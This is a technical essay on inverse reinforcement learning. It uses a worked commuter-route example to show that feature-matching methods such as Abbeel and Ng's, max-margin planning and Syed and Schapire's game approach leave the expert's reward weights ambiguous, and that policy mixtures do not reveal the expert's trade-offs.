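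However, the algorithms do not guarantee a small δ, because their stopping rule requires only that a mixture be close to the expert. If the commuter alternated between A and B, for average scores of (0.85, 0.35), each individual route would be at least 0.38 away no matter how many rounds the learner ran. Even a δ of 0 cannot determine the trade-off, since the ratios 2 : 1, 1 : 2 and 1 : 1 all pass the test perfectly.

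Averaging the weight vectors from a run has no justification for these two algorithms, even as a way to cancel out the effects of the path. In the run from D, the average gives more weight to comfort, although the vector that led to B gives more weight to time. In the run from A, the average is (−0.05, 0.45), under which C is worth 0.45 and B only 0.28, so it fails to explain the commuter's choice, although the last non-zero vector does explain it.

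The average weight vector does carry a guarantee in a different algorithm. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) wanted rewards that depend on a context, such as a patient's age and body weight, so that the learner could work out a treatment policy for a new patient. Copying one policy would not achieve this, so they looked for weights that explain the expert. They defined the loss of a weight vector as how much more the best policy earns under it than the expert does, and reduced this loss by mirror descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. In each round of one version, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights, moves the weights in the direction of μ_E − μ, and rescales them to length 1. With k features and a single context, the loss of the average weight vector after T rounds is at most of order √k/((1−γ)√T).

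Unlike Abbeel and Ng's methods, this algorithm optimises the weights themselves, so averaging them makes sense. The guarantee still concerns only how well the average weights explain the expert's behaviour, and any weights that make B the best route have a loss of zero.

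## How many different weight vectors explain the same expert?

The three runs of the projection method ended with three different weight vectors that make B the best route. The full set of such vectors, the feasible weights, contains every w that satisfies

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π.

Allowing mixtures makes the number of policies infinite, but we only need to check the corners of the feature-expectation polytope, because a mixture never earns more reward than the best policy in it. For the commuter, that means one inequality for each route they didn't take.

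| Route passed up | B's scores minus its scores | B is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.3, 0.7) | 0.7w₂ ≥ 0.3w₁ |
| C | (0.7, −0.3) | 0.7w₁ ≥ 0.3w₂ |
| D | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.2w₁ + 0.7w₂ ≥ 0 |
| E | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.7w₁ + 0.2w₂ ≥ 0 |

Chaining the inequalities in the rows for A and C gives w₁ ≥ (3/7)w₂ ≥ (9/49)w₁, which is possible only if w₁ is at least zero, and the same argument applies to w₂. The rows for D and E hold whenever both weights are at least zero, so they add no further constraint. Apart from the zero vector, B is therefore optimal exactly when both weights are positive and w₂/w₁ is between 3/7 and 7/3, inclusive.

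If the weights add up to 1, w₁ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, which means the commuter would give up between 0.43 and 2.33 units of comfort to save one unit of time. The ratios from the three runs, 2 : 1, 1 : 1 and 1 : 2, correspond to w₁ = 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33, so they all fit. The choice of B rules out a commuter who cares only about time or only about comfort, and one who dislikes either, but either of the two could matter more.

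The feasible weights also give different values to the routes the commuter didn't take. At (0.7, 0.3), A is worth 0.7 and ties with B. At (0.3, 0.7), A is worth only 0.3. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) makes the same point in general: some rewards that make an expert optimal also make a given other policy optimal, while others make it nearly optimal or very bad.

### The cone of outward directions

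On a graph with time saved on one axis and comfort on the other, the five routes are the corners of a pentagon. A weight vector is a direction on this graph, and the best route under it is the corner furthest in that direction. B is furthest in every direction between (0.7, 0.3), which is perpendicular to edge AB, and (0.3, 0.7), which is perpendicular to edge BC. These directions form a wedge of about 44 degrees, called the normal cone at B, that points outward from the pentagon. It is a cone because adding two feasible vectors, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible vector.

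Sharper corners have wider cones. The pentagon is more pointed at C than at B, and the cone at C spans about 113 degrees and includes vectors with a negative weight on time. A commuter who takes C therefore reveals less about their weights than one who takes B. The five cones together fill the plane, so every non-zero weight vector explains the choice of at least one route.

With k features, the cone at a corner has k dimensions, so a weight vector strictly inside it can change slightly in any direction and still explain the expert. On an edge the cone has k − 1 dimensions, and on a face of dimension j it has k − j. Suppose the commuter alternates between A and B, for average scores of (0.85, 0.35), halfway along the edge that joins them. This is optimal only if the two routes tie, which requires weights proportional to (0.7, 0.3). If the commuter really is indifferent, alternating determines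 the trade-off exactly, whereas always taking B is consistent with a wide range of weights.

At a point inside the pentagon, no direction points outward, so only w = 0 explains the expert. This is true of the commuter who tosses a coin between A and E. An analyst who estimates the alternating commuter's scores as (0.84, 0.35) will also find only w = 0, because this small error moves the point just inside the edge.

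### Why zero always solves the problem

Finding weights that explain the expert can also be an optimisation problem, a search of a norm ball for the w that minimises Belogolovsky and colleagues' loss, the expert's shortfall from the best policy:

L(w) = max over π of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E.

L(w) is never negative, because the maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes the expert's own. At w = 0 every policy earns zero reward, so L(0) = 0. Every norm ball contains the zero vector, so w = 0 is a solution whatever the expert did.

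Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the solutions of this kind of problem are exactly the rewards under which the expert is optimal, provided the allowed set contains at least one such reward. They also point out that a learner optimising the zero reward may adopt any policy, so one that studied a commuter on B could end up taking E.

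Requiring w to have length 1 still leaves an arc of equally good directions for the commuter on B. For the coin-tossing commuter, no vector of length 1 gives L(w) = 0. The closest is (−0.71, −0.71), with a shortfall of 0.18. Read literally, these weights describe someone who dislikes both saving time and being comfortable. If the weights instead have to be non-negative and add up to 1, the closest vector is (0.7, 0.3), with a shortfall of 0.275. The signs reverse only because the constraint changed, since the commuter's behaviour is the same in both cases.

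### Where the freedom comes from

Positive rescaling accounts for some of the freedom and does no harm, since it leaves the ratio of the weights alone.

Redundant features are more troublesome. Suppose a highway driver's features are three indicators for the left, middle and right lanes, and exactly one of them equals 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the three feature expectations of any policy add up to 10. Adding a constant c to all three weights then adds 10c to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. The weights (0, 0.2, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.3, 0) are therefore interchangeable, although the first seems to describe a driver who likes the right lane and the second a driver who dislikes the other two. The ratio of two lane weights is meaningless, but ratios of differences between weights stay the same. Under both vectors, moving from the middle lane to the right one increases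 the reward 1.5 times as much as moving from the left lane to the middle one.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms set the constant independently of the driver. The residual is the difference between two sets of lane totals that each add up to 10, so its lane entries add up to zero. If any lane has a positive weight, another must have a negative one, even if the driver likes all three.

Features of this kind are still common. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulate two kinds of traveller, one who prefers grass and one who prefers rocks, on a grid where each cell has exactly one of four terrain types. They chart the learned weight of each terrain next to the true one. If every trip lasts equally long, this comparison is meaningful only when both sets of weights have the same zero point. If trips end on arrival at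 a goal, the redundancy disappears, because a constant bonus per step makes longer trips more attractive.

Reward shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move, can give more weight vectors that explain the same expert, but only if some combination of the features can reproduce the added term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for this that requires only the features and the transition probabilities. It uses two matrices with one row for each state-action pair. The columns of the first are the features, and the columns of the second generate all the possible shaping terms. If the rank of the two matrices side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks, no combination of the features equals a shaping term other than zero.

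The lane indicators fail the test because they add up to a constant, and a constant reward is a shaping term in which h has the same value everywhere. The route example passes because, with a single decision, shaping can only add the same amount to every route, and no weights on time and comfort give all five routes the same non-zero value. A separate feature for every state-action pair can express every shaping term, so with 100 states there is a 100-dimensional family of weight changes that leave the best policies unchanged.

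Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the test to show when the reward is unique, but their result assumes that the expert chooses with a known kind of randomness. For a commuter who always takes the best route, passing the test does not narrow the 0.3-to-0.7 interval.

That interval is as wide as it is because the commuter lacked certain alternatives. Its ends depend only on where A and C lie. If A did not exist, w₂/w₁ could fall as low as −2/7, and the choice of B would be consistent with a mild dislike of comfort. A route slightly faster and slightly less comfortable than B would have tested the commuter's priorities more closely, but no such route was available.

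Another result in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's paper shows that an optimal expert's behaviour reveals little about the reward when every state-action pair can have its own. Without safety constraints, the rewards that explain such an expert are exactly those that consist of a shaping term minus a penalty, of any size, on each action the expert never takes. For the commuter, the weights (0.6, 0.4) amount to penalties of 0.1 on A, 0.3 on C, 0.4 on D and 0.5 on E, while (0.4, 0.6) gives penalties of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The choice of B shows only that none of the penalties is negative. Having just two features restricts the penalties, because the same two weights have to produce all four, but it doesn't determine them.

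### Which ambiguity can evidence remove?

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if both lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove that two rewards that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational, and they include the trivial constant reward in it.

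The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards explain the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Its behaviour in this maze could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows.

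The ambiguity in the commuter's interval is entirely experimental, since (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) lead to different choices once B closes. The ambiguity from reward shaping is mostly experimental too, since shaping preserves the best policy only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find a similar distinction for experts who choose with some randomness. The rewards that fit such an expert all produce the same behaviour under slightly different transition probabilities and any safety limits only if each equals the true reward plus a constant.

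Amin and Singh consider representational ambiguity superficial and recommend ignoring it. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but less so for reading trade-offs from the weights. Adding the same constant to all the lane weights is a representational change in their sense, yet it can turn a ratio of 2.5 between two lanes into 0.

Their experiments illustrate how poorly a single environment can determine the reward. They placed a reward of 10 on one square of a 10 by 10 grid, rewards of 1 on five others, and 0 on the rest. They then generated 100 random mazes and, in each, tried ten settings of a heuristic from Ng and Russell, given the agent's full policy. Even the best combination of maze and setting gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 on its worst square, whereas guessing 5 for every square would have been off by at most 5. Observing the agent in more mazes reduces this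 error, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an attempt to choose such environments well.

### Does seeing the whole policy help?

The inequalities that define the feasible weights depend on the expert only through μ_E, so two optimal experts with the same feature expectations have the same feasible weights, even if they behave differently. If the reward is linear in the features and "optimal" means earning the most from the usual starting states, then once μ_E is known, knowing what the expert does in each state does not narrow the feasible weights further. A policy that is optimal in this sense is also optimal in every state it reaches, so the inequalities already cover those decisions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* similarly defines the feasible set for general rewards, with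 conditions only on the states the expert reaches.

The whole policy does add information if it covers states the expert never reaches and the analyst assumes the expert would act optimally there too. Suppose route B never closes, but the commuter plans to take A if it ever did. The plan doesn't affect any actual trip, so μ_E stays at (0.7, 0.7). An analyst who knows about the plan and trusts it can conclude that A is at least as good as C, so w₁ ≥ w₂. This shrinks the interval for w₁ from 0.3–0.7 to 0.5–0.7.

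Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, define the feasible set as the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal in every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, require only that the policy be optimal from where the expert starts, and they note that earlier definitions were more restrictive because they assumed the expert has a policy everywhere. The stricter definition gives a smaller set, but using it requires knowing how the expert would act in states that its ordinary trips never reach.

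If the expert sometimes takes inferior actions in a known random pattern, its action probabilities can also provide information about the reward. Even then, according to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour cannot reveal reward shaping, or changes to the reward in places the expert never visits.

### From one reward to the whole set

Ng and Russell used heuristics to pick one reward from the feasible set. Two decades later, Metelli and colleagues studied the whole set. They analysed how imperfect knowledge of the expert's policy and of the environment causes errors in the recovered rewards, and how these errors affect policies trained on those rewards. Estimating the whole set lets researchers wait to choose a single reward until they have a reason to prefer one. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) extended the approach to fixed datasets, where the learner cannot explore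 and may have no data on the results of some actions.

Later work dropped the assumption of a single, perfect expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines demonstrations from an optimal expert with those of several weaker ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires no optimal expert. It sets an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, then keeps only the rewards consistent with every demonstrator's limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards or leave it unchanged.

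The route example shows how this can work even when nobody takes the best route. Suppose two commuters share the same non-negative weights, which add up to 1. One takes A, the other takes C, and each loses at most 0.3 per trip compared with the best route. The limit on the first commuter's loss implies that w₁ is at least 0.4, and the limit on the second's implies that it is at most 0.6. B is the best route for every value in between, so the analyst can identify it without seeing anyone take it. However, the ratio of the time weight to the comfort weight could still be anything from 2 : 3 to 3 : 2.

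The result also depends on the limits being correct. If the analyst believed that each commuter lost at most 0.1, w₁ would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so no weights would remain. Kim and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the limits never exclude the rewards they want to recover. They also require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward, which is equally uninformative, so they add further criteria for choosing a reward from the set.

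Learning the feasible set is also difficult when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that it can require at least one observation of the expert in every state, even if the reward is linear in known features. Their proof uses a one-step problem with two actions and a single feature, which equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second in every state. If the expert always takes the first action, any non-negative weight explains the behaviour. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only a weight of zero does, because the feature values are the same in that state as in all the others. A learner that has seen the expert take the first action in all but one state therefore can't determine the feasible set without observing the last state.

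Lazzati and colleagues grade each reward by how much the expert loses under it, which is L(w) in the notation above, instead of sorting rewards into feasible and infeasible. For the commuter, (0.72, 0.28) and (1, 0) are both infeasible, but the loss is 0.02 under the first and 0.3 under the second, so the first is much closer to explaining the choice of B. Their algorithm takes one proposed reward at a time and checks whether its loss is within a chosen tolerance. When the transitions are also linear in the features, the number of samples needed to learn about the environment depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

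Grading widens the range of possible trade-offs. With a tolerance of 0.05, w₁ can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, depending on the application, a reward that may lie outside the feasible set can perform better than one picked arbitrarily from inside it.

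## Why is a mixture of policies not the expert's compromise?

Abbeel and Ng's methods return a set of policies, and sometimes only a mixture of them matches the expert. The proportions in that mixture depend on which policies were available to mix, so they may not reflect the expert's priorities. A learner could take the fast route on half its trips and the comfortable one on the other half even if the expert doesn't care about speed and comfort equally.

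### How a mixture reaches the expert's scores

A learner that follows π₁ with probability λ, and π₂ otherwise, has feature expectations of

λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂).

By varying λ, a mixture can reach any point on the line between the two policies. In the commuter example, a fair coin toss between A and B scores (0.85, 0.35) on average, which no single route does. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the same construction to reach every point on the outer surface of what policies can achieve. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on it for fairness, because there may be no deterministic policy that reaches the outcome that treats several objectives most evenly.

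The formula holds only if the learner tosses the coin once per run, as Abbeel and Ng specify. Suppose a motorway has two exits, and the only feature is reaching the end of it. One policy passes both exits and the other takes the first. A learner that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the policies reaches the end half the time. If it tosses a new coin at each exit, it reaches the end a quarter of the time. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) calls these episodic mixtures and step mixtures. They differ because an average of products does not usually equal the product of the averages, as *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) explains in a more general setting. Here the average of the products is ½(1 × 1) + ½(0 × 0) = ½, and the product of the averages is ½ × ½ = ¼.

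To find the proportions once the max-margin method has stopped, Abbeel and Ng solve a quadratic program, which is an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

minimise ‖μ_E − Σ λᵢμ⁽ⁱ⁾‖₂² subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

By Carathéodory's theorem, the solution never needs more than k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features. With two features, the proportions have to satisfy three equations, one for each feature and one that makes them add up to 1. Four policies have four proportions, so the learner can always shift them in some direction without changing the average scores. It can keep shifting in that direction until one proportion reaches zero, and then drop that policy. In the driving experiment, which had 15 features, 16 policies would have been enough however many rounds the algorithm ran.

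The projection method can work without the quadratic program. In Zahavy and colleagues' version, the learner gives each new policy a share of α and multiplies all the earlier shares by 1 − α. In the three runs that ended at B, the last α was 1, so the earlier routes' shares became 0 and no mixture remained.

### The commuter who always takes the middle route

Suppose the only options are A, C and a middle route M, which scores 0.5 on both features, and the commuter always takes M.

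A learner that starts from A uses the residual (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5) as its weights. Under these weights A is worth −0.5, M is worth 0 and C is worth 0.5, so the learner adds C. It moves halfway from A to C (α = ½), which brings its average scores to (0.5, 0.5). This matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops and returns half A and half C. The only weight vector it has used is (−0.5, 0.5), which penalizes saving time. If it had started from C, it would have returned the same mixture with weights of (0.5, −0.5), which penalize comfort.

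The learner never takes M, the only route the commuter takes. The weights don't explain the commuter's choice either. M is at least as good as A only if w₂ ≥ w₁, and at least as good as C only if w₁ ≥ w₂, so it is optimal only when the two weights are equal. The last non-zero vector was feasible in the runs that ended at B, but here it led the learner to choose C, whose scores are 0.71 away from the commuter's.

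Even equal weights don't explain why the commuter takes M every day, since they make all three routes tie. Perhaps the commuter likes balance and judges a trip by the worse of its two scores. M would then be worth 0.5 and both A and C would be worth 0, so the learner would lose 0.5 on every trip despite matching the commuter's feature expectations exactly. No linear reward on these two features can express this preference. The best linear approximation, with weights of (0.25, 0.25), is off by 0.25 on each route. The learner's loss is twice this error, which is the maximum under the bound for non-linear rewards.

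### The commuter whom no weights explain

Now suppose the options are A, C, a slow and uncomfortable route O that scores 0 on both features, and a mediocre route N that scores 0.4 on both. The commuter is an imperfect expert and takes N.

N has the same scores as a mixture of 40% A, 40% C and 20% O, so it lies strictly inside the triangle formed by those three routes. Only the weights (0, 0) therefore make N optimal, as with the commuter who tosses a coin between A and E.

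The projection method finds that mixture in two rounds, starting from A.

| Round | w | A | C | O | N | Route added | Mixture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.08 | C | 50% A, 50% C |
| 2 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.08 | O | 40% A, 40% C, 20% O |

If the last weights were the commuter's preferences, the commuter would dislike both saving time and being comfortable. The weights are negative because the half-and-half mixture of A and C scores 0.5 on each feature, which is higher than the commuter's scores, so the learner has to lower its score on both to match. A learner that started from O would score too low on both, and its first weights would be (0.4, 0.4). The commuter is the same in both runs, so the signs show only whether the learner's scores are above or below the commuter's at the time.

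### Mixing proportions are not weights

In the example with M, the learner splits its trips equally between the fastest route and the most comfortable one, and M is optimal only under equal weights. The proportions match the commuter's weights only by coincidence. If M scored (0.7, 0.3) instead, the learner would match it with 70% A and 30% C, but the three routes would still lie on one line, so M would still be optimal only under equal weights. The 70/30 split gives M's position between A and C, and an analyst who took it for the commuter's trade-off would wrongly conclude that time matters more than twice as much as comfort.

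Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* proposes an alternative to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm that gives each round's policy the same share of the final mixture, 1/T after T rounds. A policy's proportion in the mixture is therefore the fraction of rounds that produced it. Syed and Schapire also note that the best mixture is never worth more than the best single policy, so a learner that knew the commuter's weights would not need to mix. Because the learner doesn't know them, it mixes policies so that its average value is close to the commuter's whatever the weights are.

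Apart from the starting policy, each component of the mixture is the best response to a different reward. In the run that matched N, C was the best route under (−0.6, 0.4) and O was the best under (−0.1, −0.1). A was the starting point, so no reward produced it. Taken literally, the mixture would describe someone whose preferences change at random each morning.

Averaging the rewards doesn't give a reward that produces the mixture. The two vectors in that run average to (−0.35, 0.15), which makes C worth 0.15 and every other route worth 0 or less. A learner that optimised this average would take C on every trip, but the mixture takes it on only 40% of them. In the example with M, the vectors from the two starting points average to (0, 0), which makes every route equally good.

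Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study goals that are convex functions of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Matching an expert is one such goal. They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward can have exactly the goal's solutions as its best policies. Any fixed reward has at least one deterministic best policy, but these goals have no deterministic solution. Their algorithm therefore keeps changing the reward and returns the average of the policies it finds.

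The same limit applies to a reward chosen after the fact to explain a mixture. If a weight vector makes an exactly matching mixture optimal, all the policies in it must have equal value, because otherwise the best of them would have a higher value than the mixture. But if their values are equal, the reward doesn't determine the proportions. With equal weights and the routes A, C and M, a mixture of 90% A and 10% C has the same value as an even mixture of the two.

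### Many mixtures match the same expert

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching feature expectations leaves both the reward and the learner's behaviour ambiguous. When the demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal, they wrote, the learner needs a mixture of policies to match its feature expectations. Many mixtures can match them, and Abbeel and Ng propose no method for choosing one.

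The original five routes show how different these mixtures can be. The erratic commuter who tosses a coin between A and E has average scores of (0.5, 0.25). A learner can match these scores by doing the same, but it can also match them by taking B on 5 trips out of 18, D on 11 and E on 2. It then takes routes the commuter never uses on 89% of its trips, yet its feature expectations still match exactly. Ziebart and colleagues worried that a learner may favour some paths over others in this way for reasons that have nothing to do with the features.

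Later work still makes this objection. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Abbeel co-wrote, describes feature matching as ambiguous for the same reason, and *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states that many policies satisfy the matching condition.

*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by the same group (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues), adds that a mixture of optimal policies may give no probability to behaviour the expert showed, while their maximum-entropy model always gives it some. The example with M is an extreme case, because an observer who used the half-and-half mixture to predict the commuter's next trip would give M a probability of zero and be wrong every time.

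### What the guarantee still provides

The ambiguity does not lower average value, so a learner that only has to match the expert's average value can use any mixture that matches the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng set out to solve this task, and their method still works for it despite the objection.

However, the guarantee covers only the average over many runs. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a mixture switches policies only between runs, so the intended averages appear only after many runs. If the commuter cares only about time, M is worth 0.5 every morning, while the learner gets 1 on some mornings and 0 on others. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which choosing between two policies with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 beats a third, deterministic policy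 on both objectives on average. It adds that such variable behaviour may not suit every context, and that a more consistent outcome may be preferable.

An analyst who wants consistency could instead pick one component and always follow it. Under any given weights, at least one component does nearly as well as the expert, because the components cannot all be below their own average, but which one depends on the weights. With the routes A, C and M, that component is A if the commuter cares more about time and C if the commuter cares more about comfort. If the commuter cares only about time and the analyst picks C, the learner gets 0 on every trip instead of 0.5.

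### Turning a mixture into a single policy

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace any mixture with a single stochastic policy of equal value. Their construction uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure xⱼ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy j takes action a in state s. If the mixture uses policy j with probability λⱼ, the new policy takes action a in state s with probability

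π̂(a|s) = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, a) / Σₐ′ Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, a′).

In each state, the new policy takes each action as often as the mixture does, giving more weight to the components that visit that state more often.

The proof has three steps.

1. The occupancy measure of any policy satisfies a set of linear equations, which require the discounted visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it from other visits.
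2. Because the equations are linear, the average of several occupancy measures satisfies them too.
3. Any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of the policy given by the formula above. The new policy therefore has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, and hence the same value.

Zahavy and colleagues state explicitly that the feature expectations are equal as well.

On the motorway, both policies arrive at the first exit, so the new policy passes it with probability ½. Only the policy that stays on the motorway arrives at the second exit, so the new policy always passes that one. It reaches the end half the time, as the mixture does, although it decides separately at each exit.

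The conversion removes the need to pick a policy at the start and remember it for the whole run. Syed and colleagues consider a single policy simpler to describe and a more natural way to prescribe behaviour. They also give a linear program that finds such a policy directly, without generating a series of reward weights. On a 128 by 128 grid, the program took about 80 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, compared with more than 300 seconds for the methods that return mixtures.

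Converting a mixture into a single policy does not make the learner behave like the expert. Choosing a route is a single decision, so the converted policy for the commuter on M takes A or C with probability ½ each, as the mixture did, and never takes M. In longer tasks, the conversion can produce runs that none of the components would. Suppose a trip has two legs, and the mixture is either fast on both or comfortable on both. If the state at the second leg does not record what happened on the first, the converted policy chooses separately for each leg, and half its trips combine one fast leg with one comfortable one. These trips result from what the state leaves out and would occur whatever the expert preferred, even though they may look like a compromise.

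A learner can also match the expert on average without matching it in each run. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the policy that is best for a single run with the one that is best over infinitely many. One of its examples is an imitation task with 12 steps and an expert distribution of one third to two thirds. If a learner could choose freely between two states at each step, and did so at random with those odds, it would get the exact split of 4 to 8 in only about 24% of runs, while a learner that kept count of its visits could get it in every run.

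The conversion also doesn't change the weights, since it uses only the occupancy measures and the mixing proportions. For the commuter on N, the converted policy takes A, C and O with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the only weights that make it optimal are still (0, 0).

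## Do other rules for choosing one weight vector find the expert's own?

The weights from Abbeel and Ng's algorithms depend on where the learner starts. Later methods try to remove that dependence by adding a rule for choosing among the vectors that fit the demonstrations. Because all of these vectors fit equally well, the rule has to use something besides the demonstrations. The chosen weights can be read as the expert's trade-off only if that addition has something to do with the expert.

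### A margin scaled by a chosen loss

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted mobile robots to plan paths across open ground the way a human trainer would. Their rule takes the shortest weight vector under which the expert beats every alternative by a required margin:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

The analyst chooses the loss L(π), which measures how badly π fails to copy the expert. For path planning, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the places that π visits and the expert doesn't. A path that shares little with the expert's must then score much worse under w, while a near copy may score almost as well. The zero vector violates the constraints if any alternative has a positive loss.

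The answer is unique because the method minimizes the vector's squared length. If two different vectors of equal length met the constraints, the vector halfway between them would also meet them and would be shorter. When no vector meets all the constraints, as with an imperfect expert, the full method allows violations but penalizes them, and the analyst also sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a route's loss is the number of kilometres it runs off B's roads. For the commuter who always takes B, only the losses on A and C affect the answer, as long as the losses on D and E are at most 2.

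| Loss on A | Loss on C | w | Time : comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (4.25, 3.25) | 1.31 : 1 |
| 2 | 1 | (3.25, 4.25) | 0.76 : 1 |

If C leaves B's roads for longer than A does, the commuter appears to care more about time than comfort. How much road two routes share has nothing to do with how the commuter values time and comfort, yet it determines which gets the larger weight. If the losses on D and E are small enough, an analyst can adjust the losses on A and C to get any ratio of the two weights strictly between 3 : 7 and 7 : 3, which is almost the full range consistent with the choice of B.

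This does not count against the method as a way of planning paths. Ratliff and colleagues describe it as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function", and they designed it to transfer a behaviour to new maps. In one test, they gave the learner a single example path that followed a road on a satellite image, and it then planned paths along roads in a different region. When the example kept to the trees instead, the learner planned a path that did the same.

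They also had a trainer label regions by hand as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the paths planned on them were much worse than those planned on the learned costs. Evidently, the costs that reproduce a behaviour can be quite different from those that seem sensible to a person.

### Weights chosen by an opponent

Syed and Schapire build their method on the game between a learner, who here picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent who picks the weights:

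maximise over ψ the minimum over w of w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E.

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. This assumption let the learner improve on the habitual commuter who takes D. It requires the analyst to fix the sign of each feature in advance, but in return the guarantee sets a minimum for the learner's performance and no maximum.

The opponent starts with equal weights. After each round, it multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that gets smaller as the learner's lead over the expert on that feature grows, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert. The number of rounds the learner needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

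For the commuter on B, the opponent starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5). B is the best route under these weights, so the learner takes it and matches the commuter on both features. Both weights then shrink by the same factor, and rescaling returns them to (0.5, 0.5), where they stay for the rest of the run. The 1:1 trade-off that an analyst would report is therefore just the algorithm's starting value.

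The game itself doesn't single out those weights either, since any w₁ from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally good for the opponent. The commuter isn't even needed to get this interval. Syed and Schapire also give a version of the game without an expert, in which the learner simply maximises its worst-case value. On the five routes, the learner again takes B and the opponent's best weights are again those with w₁ from 0.3 to 0.7. (The two games coincide because B scores 0.7 on both features, so subtracting its value lowers every payoff by 0.7.)

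When the expert is poor, the opponent's best weights can be unique and still be unrelated to the expert's. Against the habitual commuter on D, the opponent should choose (0.7, 0.3). These weights make A and B equally good and limit the learner's gain to 0.35, the lowest the opponent can achieve. But the commuter valued time and comfort equally. The weights also don't explain the choice of D, because under them D is worth 0.35, while A and B are each worth 0.7.

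Syed and Schapire compared the game method with the projection method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A "bad" expert drove slowly while trying to hit other cars and leave the road. It averaged 2.23 collisions per second and went off the road 8 times per second. The projection method matched both figures exactly, while the game method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. A "fast" expert drove at top speed, was indifferent to collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. The projection method matched that rate too, while the game method had 0.5 collisions per second at the same speed.

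The game method produced better driving, but the improvement came from the signs of the features. With no expert, the method produced the same result as with the bad expert: driving at medium speed without collisions or excursions. The bad expert wanted collisions, and no non-negative weights on these features can express that preference, so the method could not have recovered this driver's priorities from any amount of data.

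An analyst who is unsure of the sign of a feature's weight can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature reduces the possible gain to zero, and the learner goes back to copying the expert, including the expert's collisions.

### Weights as multipliers

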